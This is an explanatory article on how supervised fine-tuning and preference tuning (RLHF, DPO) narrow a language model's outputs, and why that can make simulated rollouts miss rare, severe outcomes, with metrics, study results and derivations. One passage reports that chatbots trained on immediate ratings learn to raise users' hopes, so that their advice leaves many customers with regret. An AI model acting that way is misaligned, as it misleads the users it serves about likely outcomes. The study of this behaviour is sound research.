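# How preference tuning narrows a language model's outputs, and what that does to sampling for rare outcomes

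## Drawing many continuations from a tuned language model

A language model writes text by drawing one word or word fragment at a time from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a different text each time. Developers turn such a model into a chat assistant by training it further, partly on human judgments of good and bad answers. After this training, the answers to any one prompt usually vary less, sometimes much less. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse.

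In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the prompt "Name a random city in the world" at default settings. The vast majority of the answers were "Valparaíso, Chile", with or without the user's chat history. Valparaíso is a fine answer on its own, and a user who asks once will probably find it random. The problem is visible only when someone asks many times and compares the answers.

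The Valparaíso example illustrates narrowing but doesn't measure it, since it uses only one prompt and one model, and the repetition in it is harmless. Repetition matters more when people use a model to look for rare outcomes of a decision. They describe the decision, have the model write what happens next, and repeat this many times, hoping that a few continuations will show an unlikely and severe consequence. If the model's outputs are too narrow, these people may miss the consequences that matter most to them.

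### Tokens, probabilities and samples

A language model works with tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, and punctuation marks. Given a prompt and any text that follows it so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which can contain more than 80,000. The sampling software draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the next position, and the process repeats until the text ends. A finished text drawn this way is called a sample.

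The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it. For a prompt x and a text y made of d tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(y_d | y₁ … y_{d−1}, x)

A text made of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.36, their product. Even an ordinary text of several hundred tokens has a tiny probability, so the chance of one exact text is seldom of interest. A simulation is used to estimate the chance of an outcome, such as a patient getting better. Many different texts can end in that outcome, and its probability is the sum of p(y | x) over all of them.

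A model can therefore vary its wording a good deal while its stories keep ending the same way, and a few tokens can largely determine the ending. If a story has reached the words "By morning the pain was" and the model gives "gone" a probability of 0.99, the ending is close to settled, however freely the wording varied before.

Two sampling settings, temperature and top-p, change the token probabilities without changing the model. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Values of T above 1 flatten the distribution and values below 1 sharpen it. A higher temperature makes neglected but sensible continuations more likely, but it also makes nonsense more likely. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach p, say 0.95, so a text that needs one of the dropped tokens can never appear.

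### From base model to tuned model

In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust it to give more probability to the token that actually came next. The model scores best when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If a phrase continues one way seven times in ten and another way three times in ten, and nothing earlier in the text tells the two apart, the best prediction is 70% and 30%. This training produces a base model and pushes it to give unlikely continuations roughly as much probability as their frequency warrants.

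A base model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, then a series of dated events and remarks about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B is a tuned model, meaning a base model trained further on demonstrations, preferences or rewards. It gives Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops. People who want a simulator that follows instructions will therefore tend to pick a tuned model.

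That further training usually has three stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), keeps the pretraining objective of predicting the next token but applies it to pairs of prompts and good responses. By learning to reproduce these responses, the model learns to follow instructions and format its answers.

Preference tuning comes next, and it works on whole responses. Lambert stresses that it teaches the model which of two responses is better, and so also what to avoid, whereas SFT only supplies a response to copy. The older form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its responses higher. Since the scores only approximate what people want, the training objective normally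 includes a KL penalty, which grows as the model's distribution moves away from that of a reference model, typically the model as it stood after SFT. Direct preference optimization (DPO) omits the reward model and its training loop, and adjusts the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, a program scores the model's outputs. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for identifying which texts a model was trained on, describes the change as replacing the learned reward model with a fixed, rule-based verifier. The verifier might run a unit test on a piece of code or compare a final answer with the correct one. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training, Verma (2026) writes that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and checkable rewards teach judgment.

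*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of models whose data and intermediate versions are all public. The 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 processors. Pretraining on some 5.5 trillion tokens and two short follow-up phases took about 47 of those days. SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, including repeated runs to find good settings, took the remaining nine. Turning the base model into the tuned model therefore used a small share of the total computing time.

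The boundary between base and tuned models is not sharp. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed instructions and worked reasoning into one of the follow-up training phases that produced their base model. A recent base model may therefore have been trained on a fair amount of assistant-style text. The later stages also vary. The same team trained some versions with reinforcement learning on checkable rewards directly from the base model, without SFT or preference tuning first.

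### Why anyone draws many rollouts

A rollout is one sampled continuation of a situation, written by a language model, that ends in an outcome. Rollouts are useful when the quality of a decision depends on what happens afterwards, and waiting to find out would be slow, expensive or cruel. Advice is the clearest example, and hindsight simulation is a method designed for it.

In ordinary RLHF, a rater judges advice immediately. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that the rater is therefore guessing how the advice will turn out, and that the advice itself influences that guess. Training on these ratings rewards a chatbot for raising hopes. *RLHS* proposes delaying the rating. After the user has acted on the advice, a language model acting as a world model simulates the result, and the rater sees that result before rating the advice.

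Liang and colleagues' main test is a simulated online shop. The chatbot has a table with the price and eight features of each of three products. The customer cannot see the table and has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The customer questions the chatbot, buys one of the products or none, learns from the simulation whether the purchase meets the requirement, and then compares the service with a rival shop's. During training, a large Llama model played both the customer and the world model, while the chatbots were smaller Llama models. The researchers built similar settings for restaurants and online courses.

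They then tested two of the trained shop chatbots on 200 human participants. Right after the conversation, participants rated the two about equally on a five-point scale, giving 3.74 to the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 to the one trained with hindsight. But once participants had learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the scores were 2.65 and 3.71. The regret rate was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second.

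Liang and colleagues want to raise the user's expected benefit, averaged over all the outcomes that the world model considers possible. In their formal account, training estimates this average by repeatedly sampling states of the world and simulating what follows. The world model can work without seeing the conversation, so the chatbot cannot make its forecast more optimistic. They argue that even an inaccurate world model will therefore help somewhat, and a further experiment supports this. On a scale from −1 to 1, training on immediate ratings left simulated customers with an average benefit of −0.71. Hindsight from the large world model raised it to 0.18, and hindsight from the much weaker chatbot model, used as its own world model, raised it to 0.12.

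Shopping is an easy test, though, because a table lists whether a television has 8K resolution, and one rollout is enough to check. Medical advice is different, because the same advice can leave most people unharmed and injure a few. A world model that leaves out the injuries for every piece of advice, good or bad, still satisfies the independence condition, but it makes reckless advice look as safe as careful advice. Liang and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that a simple query may not capture long chains of cause and effect, but their experiments do not test for rare harms.

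An invented example makes the difficulty easier to follow. A chatbot tells someone with a stomach ache to treat it at home for a week, and a simulator has to write what follows from that advice. Suppose the true chances are these:

| Outcome | True chance |
|---|---|
| No harm | 90% |
| Minor harm | 9% |
| Severe harm | 1% |

These figures are made up, not taken from a medical study. Severe harm is the rare outcome here, and it dominates any sensible assessment of the advice. If a minor harm counts as 1 and a severe harm as 100 (also made-up values), the expected harm is 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.09, and severe cases contribute more than nine tenths of it. Someone whose rollouts happened to include no severe cases, but were otherwise typical, would estimate the expected harm at about 0.09, a twelfth of the true figure.

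A simulator that reproduced the true chances would write one severe case in every hundred rollouts on average. A real simulator can miss that rate for two separate reasons. The base model may have the chances wrong because the text it learned from reports stomach aches in a skewed way. Tuning may then shift the chances again, and mode collapse concerns this second shift.

### The first reports

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a forum post from the AI safety company Conjecture, is the best-known early account. It compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a tuned model, with an older base model called davinci. When asked "Are bugs real?", the tuned model gave almost the same evasive reply every time, often with more than 99% of the probability on a single token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured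 97. The post originally attributed this behaviour to RLHF, including in its title, but its author later added a correction and an apology because text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF. According to a comment under *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI later said the model was trained with FeedME, a supervised method that fine-tunes on highly rated samples.

In 2023 a second post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, repeated the number test on text-davinci-003, which really was an RLHF model, and the preference for 97 did not recur. The writer Gwern was unconvinced and replied that the spread of probability over the next token may be the wrong thing to measure. He cited an anecdote from Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, about a model that OpenAI had trained too hard to produce positive sentiment, and whose stories all ended at a wedding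 party. Such a model could spread its probability over many tokens at each step and still always reach the same ending. Gwern's own notes, *Generative AI mode collapse*, add that tuned models lose the ability to simulate diverse populations. He bases this on experience and offers no measurements, but a model that simulated patients and had all of them recover would have the same fault as the one whose stories all ended at a wedding party.

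## How much variety is lost, by which measure, and at which training stage

Gwern objected that Conjecture's number test may have measured the wrong thing, and that objection is relevant to every later study of mode collapse. Researchers now measure variety in several ways, and a model can gain variety by one measure while losing most of it by another.

### Five measures

Researchers usually measure variety by sampling several outputs per prompt, scoring how much they differ, and averaging the scores over many prompts. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) samples 16 outputs per prompt and uses the first four of the measures described here.

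The simplest counts distinct n-grams. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and a set of outputs with more different n-grams has more varied wording. Longer outputs contain more of them by chance, so researchers divide the count by the number that random drawing would produce. With U different n-grams among T in total, and a vocabulary of V tokens, the score is:

U / (V × (1 − ((V − 1) / V)^T))

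The score is averaged over n-gram lengths from 1 to 5 and reflects only wording. "The scan showed a tumour" and "The scan showed no tumour" differ by one word but describe opposite outcomes, while "The pain had gone by morning" and "When she woke, nothing hurt" share no words but describe the same outcome.

Embedding distance is meant to measure differences in meaning. A separate model converts each output into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of outputs. It is 0 if every output has the same vector and close to 1 if the outputs are unrelated. But each vector represents a whole text, so two long stories that differ only in the last sentence will usually get similar vectors, even if only one of those sentences reports a death.

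The Vendi score expresses the same similarities as an effective number of different outputs. For sixteen outputs, it ranges from 1 if all are identical to 16 if all are completely dissimilar. To compute it, researchers take the K-by-K matrix of similarities between K outputs, divide it by K, and find its eigenvalues λ, which sum to 1. The score is exp(−Σ λ ln λ). If the outputs fall into groups, with identical outputs within each group and complete dissimilarity between groups, the nonzero eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the set. Because the score uses the same embeddings as embedding distance, it misses the same differences between outputs, and agreement between the two measures is not independent evidence.

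Measuring contradiction between outputs comes closer to what a simulation needs. A classifier estimates how likely one sentence is to imply another and how likely it is to contradict it. Researchers subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication, average the difference over all pairs of outputs, and subtract that average from 1. A score near 0 means the outputs imply one another, a score of 1 is neutral, and a score above 1 means contradiction outweighs implication. But a contradiction about the colour of a door counts as much as one about whether a patient lived. Karouzos and colleagues also match sentences by position, so the endings of two stories of different lengths may never be compared.

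Entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and is 0 when one option has all of it. Researchers usually apply it to the next token, because the model supplies those probabilities directly. In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) separate variety in token predictions from variety in finished outputs, and find that SFT and reward-based tuning affect the two differently. Token entropy is therefore a poor substitute for counting how often each ending occurs in the finished texts.

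### Wording, outcomes and one rare outcome

People use these scores as evidence that the wording varies, that the outcomes vary, or that a particular rare outcome still has some probability. Distinct n-grams provide evidence about the wording, while embedding distance, the Vendi score and contradiction provide some evidence about the outcomes. None of these scores measures the probability of a particular rare outcome.

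The medical example shows how far apart these can be. Suppose an ideal embedding gave all rollouts with the same outcome identical vectors, and rollouts with different outcomes completely dissimilar ones. Three sets of 100 rollouts would then score as follows:

| No harm / minor / severe | Mean embedding distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 90 / 9 / 1 (the true chances) | 0.18 | 1.43 |
| 91 / 9 / 0 | 0.17 | 1.35 |
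| 80 / 20 / 0 | 0.32 | 1.65 |

Losing the only severe case barely changes either score, because one rollout in a hundred appears in only 2% of the pairs. The third simulator scores highest despite producing no severe cases, because it produces too many minor ones. Real embeddings would give less tidy results. To estimate how much probability of severe harm remains, someone has to classify how each rollout ends and count the severe cases.

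### The first controlled comparisons

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) was the first controlled study of variety across the stages of RLHF. It used Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and following instructions. For each task, it compared the model after SFT with the same model after RLHF. It also tested best-of-16, in which the SFT model generates 16 outputs and the reward model picks the best. Best-of-16 uses the reward model without retraining the language model, so it helps separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the training.

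For each of 500 inputs, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 outputs at temperature 1 and scored them on distinct n-grams, embedding distance and contradiction. To see whether a model writes similar text whatever the question, they also scored a set containing one output from each input. RLHF substantially reduced variety among answers to the same input. The reduction across inputs was smaller and appeared on only some measures. However, the RLHF models performed better on unfamiliar inputs, such as news articles for a model trained to summarise Reddit posts.

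This comparison starts at SFT, so it leaves out any variety that SFT removed from the base model. On the instruction task, the SFT model may already have been narrow because it was trained on answers written by text-davinci-003, the RLHF model in Conjecture's second number test.

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) looked for long passages that recur across samples. They drew 100 outputs for each of 80 short prompts from base models and RLHF models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. They set top-p at 0.7 for the base model and 0.9 for the RLHF model to give the two similar overall n-gram variety, but the most common ten-word phrase for a prompt still appeared in 60% of the RLHF model's outputs on average. About a quarter of the outputs shared a run of 25 words, roughly a sentence.

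Li and colleagues then aligned the outputs using software designed for comparing genetic sequences. The RLHF outputs overlapped most at the beginning and the end, with freer text in between. This is worrying for anyone who reads outcomes from endings, though the shared endings may be little more than stock closing remarks, since the prompts asked for things like an explanation of how Python differs from JavaScript.

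The models' token probabilities bear more directly on rollouts. When the RLHF models continued their own text, their most likely token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. Far fewer tokens had a probability above one in a hundred million than in the base models. On text written by people, however, slightly more tokens exceeded that threshold in the RLHF models. The narrowing thus appeared mainly when the models continued their own writing, which is how they produce rollouts.

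### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Earlier studies disagreed about which training stage causes the loss of variety. Karouzos and colleagues cite studies that attributed it to DPO in stories, to the reward step in creative tasks, and to SFT in reasoning. Olmo 3's intermediate versions are public, so the team could compare the stages within one model family. They tested 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters and all from the same base model, on 15 tasks. The tasks included summaries, programming, school mathematics, stories and questions about contested values, and most had about 500 prompts.

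The versions belong to three lines. The Think line learns to write out its reasoning before answering. Its SFT stage uses about 2.3 million examples written by the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line answers directly and learns from a broader mix of sources, including several GPT models. Both lines then go through DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. The RL-Zero line skips SFT and DPO.

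The table gives the change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value, averaged over the 15 tasks:

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Much of the loss came before preference tuning. In the Think line, SFT accounts for nearly all of it. In the Instruct line, SFT accounts for 38 of the 66 points lost and DPO for 23. The Olmo figures give some support to the argument in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* that there is no strong reason to expect more collapse from RLHF than from other fine-tuning.

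Even so, preference tuning with DPO often removed a lot of variety in the Instruct line when earlier training had left variety to lose. On summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, SFT removed 20% of the base model's variety and DPO another 53%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, SFT removed 8% and DPO 48%. DPO sometimes increased variety instead. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it restored 21 points in the Instruct line, and reinforcement learning then removed 37.

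The stages are also less separate than they appear in the table. The Instruct line's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, which had already lost 62%, so the Instruct figure of 38% is the loss that remained after a partial recovery. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery to the broader data, but note that retraining a collapsed model may have effects of its own. Nobody tested this by training two otherwise identical models, one on few sources and one on many. The models that wrote the SFT examples were themselves tuned, so part of the loss at SFT may be narrowness copied from them. Demonstrations written by many different people might have reduced variety less.

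RL-Zero's 93% is hard to apply to preference tuning, because most of its rewards were for things like correct mathematics or working code, not for answers that people like. The RL-Zero models also gave worse answers, solving 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems on a single attempt, compared with 93% for the final Think model.

Story writing is the task closest to writing rollouts, and there the measures disagree sharply:

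| Model, on story prompts | Distinct n-grams | Embedding distance | Vendi score | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.23 | 0.54 | 6.9 | 1.16 |
| Think, after SFT | 0.73 | 0.24 | 2.9 | 1.13 |
| Think, final | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.6 | 1.12 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 0.72 | 0.28 | 3.2 | 1.02 |
| Instruct, final | 0.79 | 0.20 | 2.6 | 1.02 |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 0.33 | 0.54 | 7.0 | 1.16 |

Word variety more than tripled while variety of meaning fell by more than half. Someone skimming 16 stories from a tuned model would see fresh phrasing in each and could easily miss that there were only two or three distinct stories. Part of the rise in word variety may only reflect how repetitive the base model's text was at a low temperature. At its recommended settings, the base model's word variety score was 0.36 instead of 0.23, still far below the tuned models' scores.

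The contradiction scores fell much less, especially in the Think line. This could mean that the stories' plots still differed. Karouzos and colleagues found a similar pattern on questions about contested values, but could not tell whether the model was expressing different positions or was just inconsistent.

They also tested whether the written reasoning was causing the narrowness, by making the Think models answer without it. They conclude that this recovers no variety and that the collapse lies in the model's weights. On summaries of Reddit posts, however, embedding distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. Those summaries also got much worse, beating a reference summary 12.5% of the time instead of 38%. Variety stayed about the same on most other tasks.

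The sampling settings limit what the study can show about rare outcomes. All models ran at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, which makes the comparison fair but removes unlikely tokens from every model, including the base. If one token decided the outcome in the medical example, top-p sampling would drop the token for severe harm even if the model gave it the correct probability of 1%.

### Removed errors and lost answers

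Training should reduce variety that comes from errors. If a model gives 16 different answers to a sum, at least 15 are wrong. For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured embedding distance twice, once over all outputs and once over the correct ones only. If training only removes errors, only the first figure falls, but if the correct answers also become more alike, both fall.

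The share of the fall in variety that was real narrowing, rather than the removal of errors, varied a great deal by task. IFEval tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions about things like format, and there are usually many good ways to comply. On IFEval, about 83% of the fall remained when only correct outputs were counted. On MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems, Karouzos and colleagues put the share at 38%, but the averages they publish imply about 62%, so the exact figure depends on the calculation. On HumanEval, another programming set, the share was under 10%.

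They did not make this split for stories or contested values, which have no answer key and are the tasks most like a simulation.

The TruthfulQA results come closer to a search for unlikely answers. On a single attempt, the base model answered correctly 10.0% of the time, the final Think model 8.6% and the final Instruct model 8.1%. With 16 attempts, the base model found at least one right answer for 28.5% of the questions, the Think model for 19.3% and the Instruct model for 19.6%. The tuned models were only slightly worse on one attempt, but repeating the question helped them much less. On the geometry problems, training had improved the models' ability, so the tuned models did better than the base model with both one attempt and 16.

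In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should count only variety among acceptable outputs, since random tokens are extremely varied but useless. They gave models 108 programming tasks that specified the kind of input but not what the program should do with it. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input, and two valid programs counted as different if they returned different results. In its simplest form, the score is the number of different valid programs divided by 32.

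By this score, tuned models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families beat their base models, and models tuned on preferences beat those with SFT alone. Reinforcement learning produced the largest gains over SFT. Ordinary embedding distance reversed this ranking and put the base models far ahead. The results for 100 story prompts were similar when another language model judged the stories' quality and how much they differed.

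An invented example shows how both rankings can be right. If 4 of a base model's 32 programs run and all 4 are different, it scores 4/32. If 28 of a tuned model's 32 programs run but only 10 are different, it scores 10/32. The tuned model repeats itself more but still produces more distinct working programs. Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models produced more duplicates among their valid programs than SFT models did, but wrote so many more valid programs that they still scored higher.

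The two studies agree on more than their titles suggest. In both, preference-tuned models produce acceptable outputs more often, but those outputs are more alike. The tuned model is probably the better choice for someone who wants 10 usable programs from 32 attempts.

### When an unlikely outcome looks like an error

Someone looking for rare consequences also needs to discard bad rollouts. A base model may drift off the subject or turn a patient's story into a forum thread, and neither is a finding about stomach aches. To that extent, Shypula and colleagues are right that a high raw diversity score for a base model proves little.

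It is hard to decide which outputs are bad. Running a program shows whether it works, however unusual it is, but there is no such test for a rollout, and a judge may mistake a rare outcome for an impossible one. In the medical example, a judge who asks whether a rollout describes the likely result of the advice would reject every severe case and most of the minor ones. The simulator would then appear more accurate as it produced fewer harmful outcomes.

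The score for stories has the same weakness when applied unchanged to rollouts. It multiplies the difference between two texts by the quality of each. Suppose a judge gives ordinary recoveries a quality of 0.9 and a burst appendix 0.2 because it seems far-fetched. Two recoveries can then contribute at most 0.81 to the score, while a recovery paired with the burst appendix can contribute at most 0.18, even though the burst appendix is the rollout that matters most.

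A better filter would keep rollouts that are coherent, fit the given facts and could happen, regardless of how likely they are. With such a filter, the comparison among correct outputs by Karouzos and colleagues becomes the more worrying one, because it shows that acceptable answers also grow more alike. Their TruthfulQA result also suggests that when the answer sought is unlikely, a few more good answers per attempt may not make up for the lost variety.

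But this is an extrapolation, because neither these two studies nor those of Kirk and colleagues and Li and colleagues measured the probability of a rare severe outcome before and after tuning. Measuring that would require situations with known probabilities and a count of how often rollouts end in the severe outcome. A model could lose 62% of its embedding distance by dropping odd digressions and still produce severe outcomes in 1% of rollouts, or it could stop producing them while its embedding distance hardly changed.

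### Asking for the missing answer

If a severe case doesn't turn up by itself, the user can ask for one, but the model may not be able to produce it. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes default collapse from loss of steerability. A model shows default collapse when nearly all its answers to a neutral prompt take one side. It loses steerability when it can no longer take the other side on request. A model could have the first problem without the second, and the user could then get the missing answers by asking for them.

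Dierking and colleagues tested whether the two go together by training models to favour one side of a question. They used everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or keep it flexible. Each pair of answers represents opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions, such as individual choice versus duty to the group. They trained a separate copy of each model towards each end of each dimension, then tested it on questions it had not seen. They counted a question as steerable only if the model, instructed to take each side in turn, picked the requested answer both times.

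With SFT on Llama-3.1, the trained side became the default on essentially all the test questions. Steerability fell from 88% to 0.9%, and the models' ability to recognise which answer matched a described view fell from 76% to 11%. Steerability also declined in related experiments with RLHF and DPO, and it fell further when the penalty for leaving the reference model was weaker.

These figures come from multiple-choice questions, the format also used in training. The models kept much more of their flexibility when they wrote answers in their own words. A judge rated how well they followed an instruction to take the untrained side, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full compliance, and the average fell from 6.28 to 5.12. Models that almost never chose the untrained side from a list could often still argue for it in prose. Because rollouts are prose, this less alarming result is more relevant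 to simulation.

The multiple-choice loss was also easy to repair. Dierking and colleagues briefly trained the collapsed models further to recognise which answer fitted which view. Recognition and steerability both rose above 90%, while the default stayed largely the same. Some of the recovery may have come from the close similarity between the recognition questions and the steering instructions, but the models had evidently not lost the ability to give the other view permanently.

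The experiment isolates an extreme case, and Dierking and colleagues do not present it as representative of released models, whose training combines many aims. It also concerns opinions, and a model may respond differently when asked to simulate a medical disaster. If the model complies, the rollout can show how the advice might lead to severe harm and what warning signs might come first. The rollout can't be used to estimate how often such harm occurs, because the user chose the outcome in advance.

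## Why preference tuning concentrates probability

RLHF trains a model towards an explicit mathematical objective, so one can work out which distribution would score best on it. That distribution can be far narrower than the reference model's. Successful training may therefore itself reduce the variety of a model's outputs.

### The objective and its best solution

Take a prompt x and a response y. Let r(x, y) be the reward model's score for the response, π_ref(y | x) its probability under the reference model, and π(y | x) its probability under the model in training. RLHF looks for the π that maximises:

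J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of responses drawn from π. The second is the KL penalty, weighted by β. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), also over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses and positive otherwise.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the KL penalty, the best model would put all its probability on the response with the highest reward, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) give a simple case in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. If 51% of raters prefer one of two answers, an accurate reward model scores that answer slightly higher, and a model that only maximises reward never gives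 the other one.

With the penalty, the best solution takes a few lines to derive. Define a new distribution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Putting this in place of r in the objective cancels the π_ref terms and leaves:

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

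The first term does not depend on π. The second reaches its optimum, zero, only when π equals π*. The optimal model under RLHF is therefore the reference model with every probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and the results rescaled so they sum to 1. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives the same derivation for β = 1. DPO targets the same optimum.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence. The reference model is the prior belief, and exp(r/β) serves as the evidence. This is a reasonable way to think about an assistant that should give good answers, but it is odd for a simulator, because a rater's liking for a story would count as evidence that the story happened.

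### What a gap in reward does

The constant Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, build their argument on the resulting ratio:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = (π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)) × exp((r₁ − r₂)/β)

If the two rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the ratio stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. In the medical example, if every realistic story earned the same reward, training would leave the chances of 90%, 9% and 1% unchanged.

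If the rewards differ, the gap is divided by β and then goes into an exponential. Here is the effect of a gap of 0.1 on two responses that the reference model considers equally likely:

| β | Odds in favour of the better-scored response |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 |
| 0.001 | more than 10⁴³ to 1 |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of β. Its effect depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward is equivalent to halving β. With rewards that run from 0 to 1 and β at 0.001, even a gap of 0.1 between two responses effectively eliminates the lower-scored one.

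GX-Chen and colleagues argue that collapse, which other researchers had blamed on poor exploration or badly tuned penalties, is often the correct solution to the usual objective. More computing power or better optimisation would then only bring the model closer to collapse. They identify two situations where this happens. In one, rewards vary and β is small, so the best-scored responses receive nearly all the probability. In the other, several good responses earn the same reward but start with very different probabilities, and training never raises the unlikely ones relative to the likely ones.

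For a simulator, only the first situation is a problem. GX-Chen and colleagues count a distribution as diverse if every high-reward response has a high probability. By that standard, a 90/9/1 split is a failure, even though it is the correct distribution here. Their remedy adds reward to good but unlikely responses until all the good ones are equally probable. This suits drug discovery, one of their test tasks, because a chemist wants many different molecules. If the three medical outcomes were single responses that all counted as good, the remedy would give each a third of the probability.

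### When equal rewards still collapse

Real training may not end where the formula says it should. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce either "1" or "2" at random. Both answers earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. They repeated the ordinary training with several values of β and several random starts, and in all but one run the model ended up giving a single answer, usually "1", which the base model already favoured. In theory, equal rewards should have left the ratio between the two answers unchanged. The collapse therefore went further than the optimal solution requires, unless the base model was already extremely lopsided.

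One explanation is the path that training takes. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an idealised model that picks directly among outcomes and learns by small steps towards a higher average reward. Write p_i for the probability of outcome i and a_i for its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. Then:

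d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

The push on each outcome is its advantage multiplied by its current probability. Suppose a model writes "1" 60% of the time, "2" 30% of the time and something malformed 10% of the time. If "1" and "2" each earn a reward of 1 and malformed answers earn 0, the average reward is 0.9, so "1" and "2" both have an advantage of 0.1. The upward push is 0.06 for "1" and 0.03 for "2", so "1" becomes more likely relative to "2". In the medical example, if all three outcomes earned the same reward and a few nonsensical rollouts earned less, the push for a severe case would be a ninetieth of the push for a recovery.

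Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under this objective and say that a KL penalty only opposes it. They demonstrate the collapse on a small grid with equal rewards at its corners, where standard training put most of the probability on one corner. Their remedy divides each reward by the outcome's current probability, so that the model learns to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. A simulator with three equally rewarded outcomes would then again produce each one a third of the time.

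Collapse is probably not inevitable for language models in practice. The equation implies that the pressure toward it fades as bad answers disappear, because the advantages are all zero once every answer earns the same reward. Karouzos and colleagues note that the reinforcement learning stage of the Olmo 3 Think and Instruct lines used no KL penalty, yet embedding distance changed by only a few points in that stage, and in the Think line it rose. Embedding distance can miss the loss of a rare outcome, though, so this result only rules out a wholesale collapse.

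### How a majority preference takes over

Since reward models learn from comparisons, one can restate the formula in terms of votes. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that raters prefer y₁ to y₂ with a probability p that depends only on the gap in reward:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Rearranged, exp(r₁ − r₂) = p / (1 − p). A gap of 1 therefore corresponds to a preference of about 73%. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, use this assumption to find the best solution for a choice between two responses. In ratio form:

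π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = (π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

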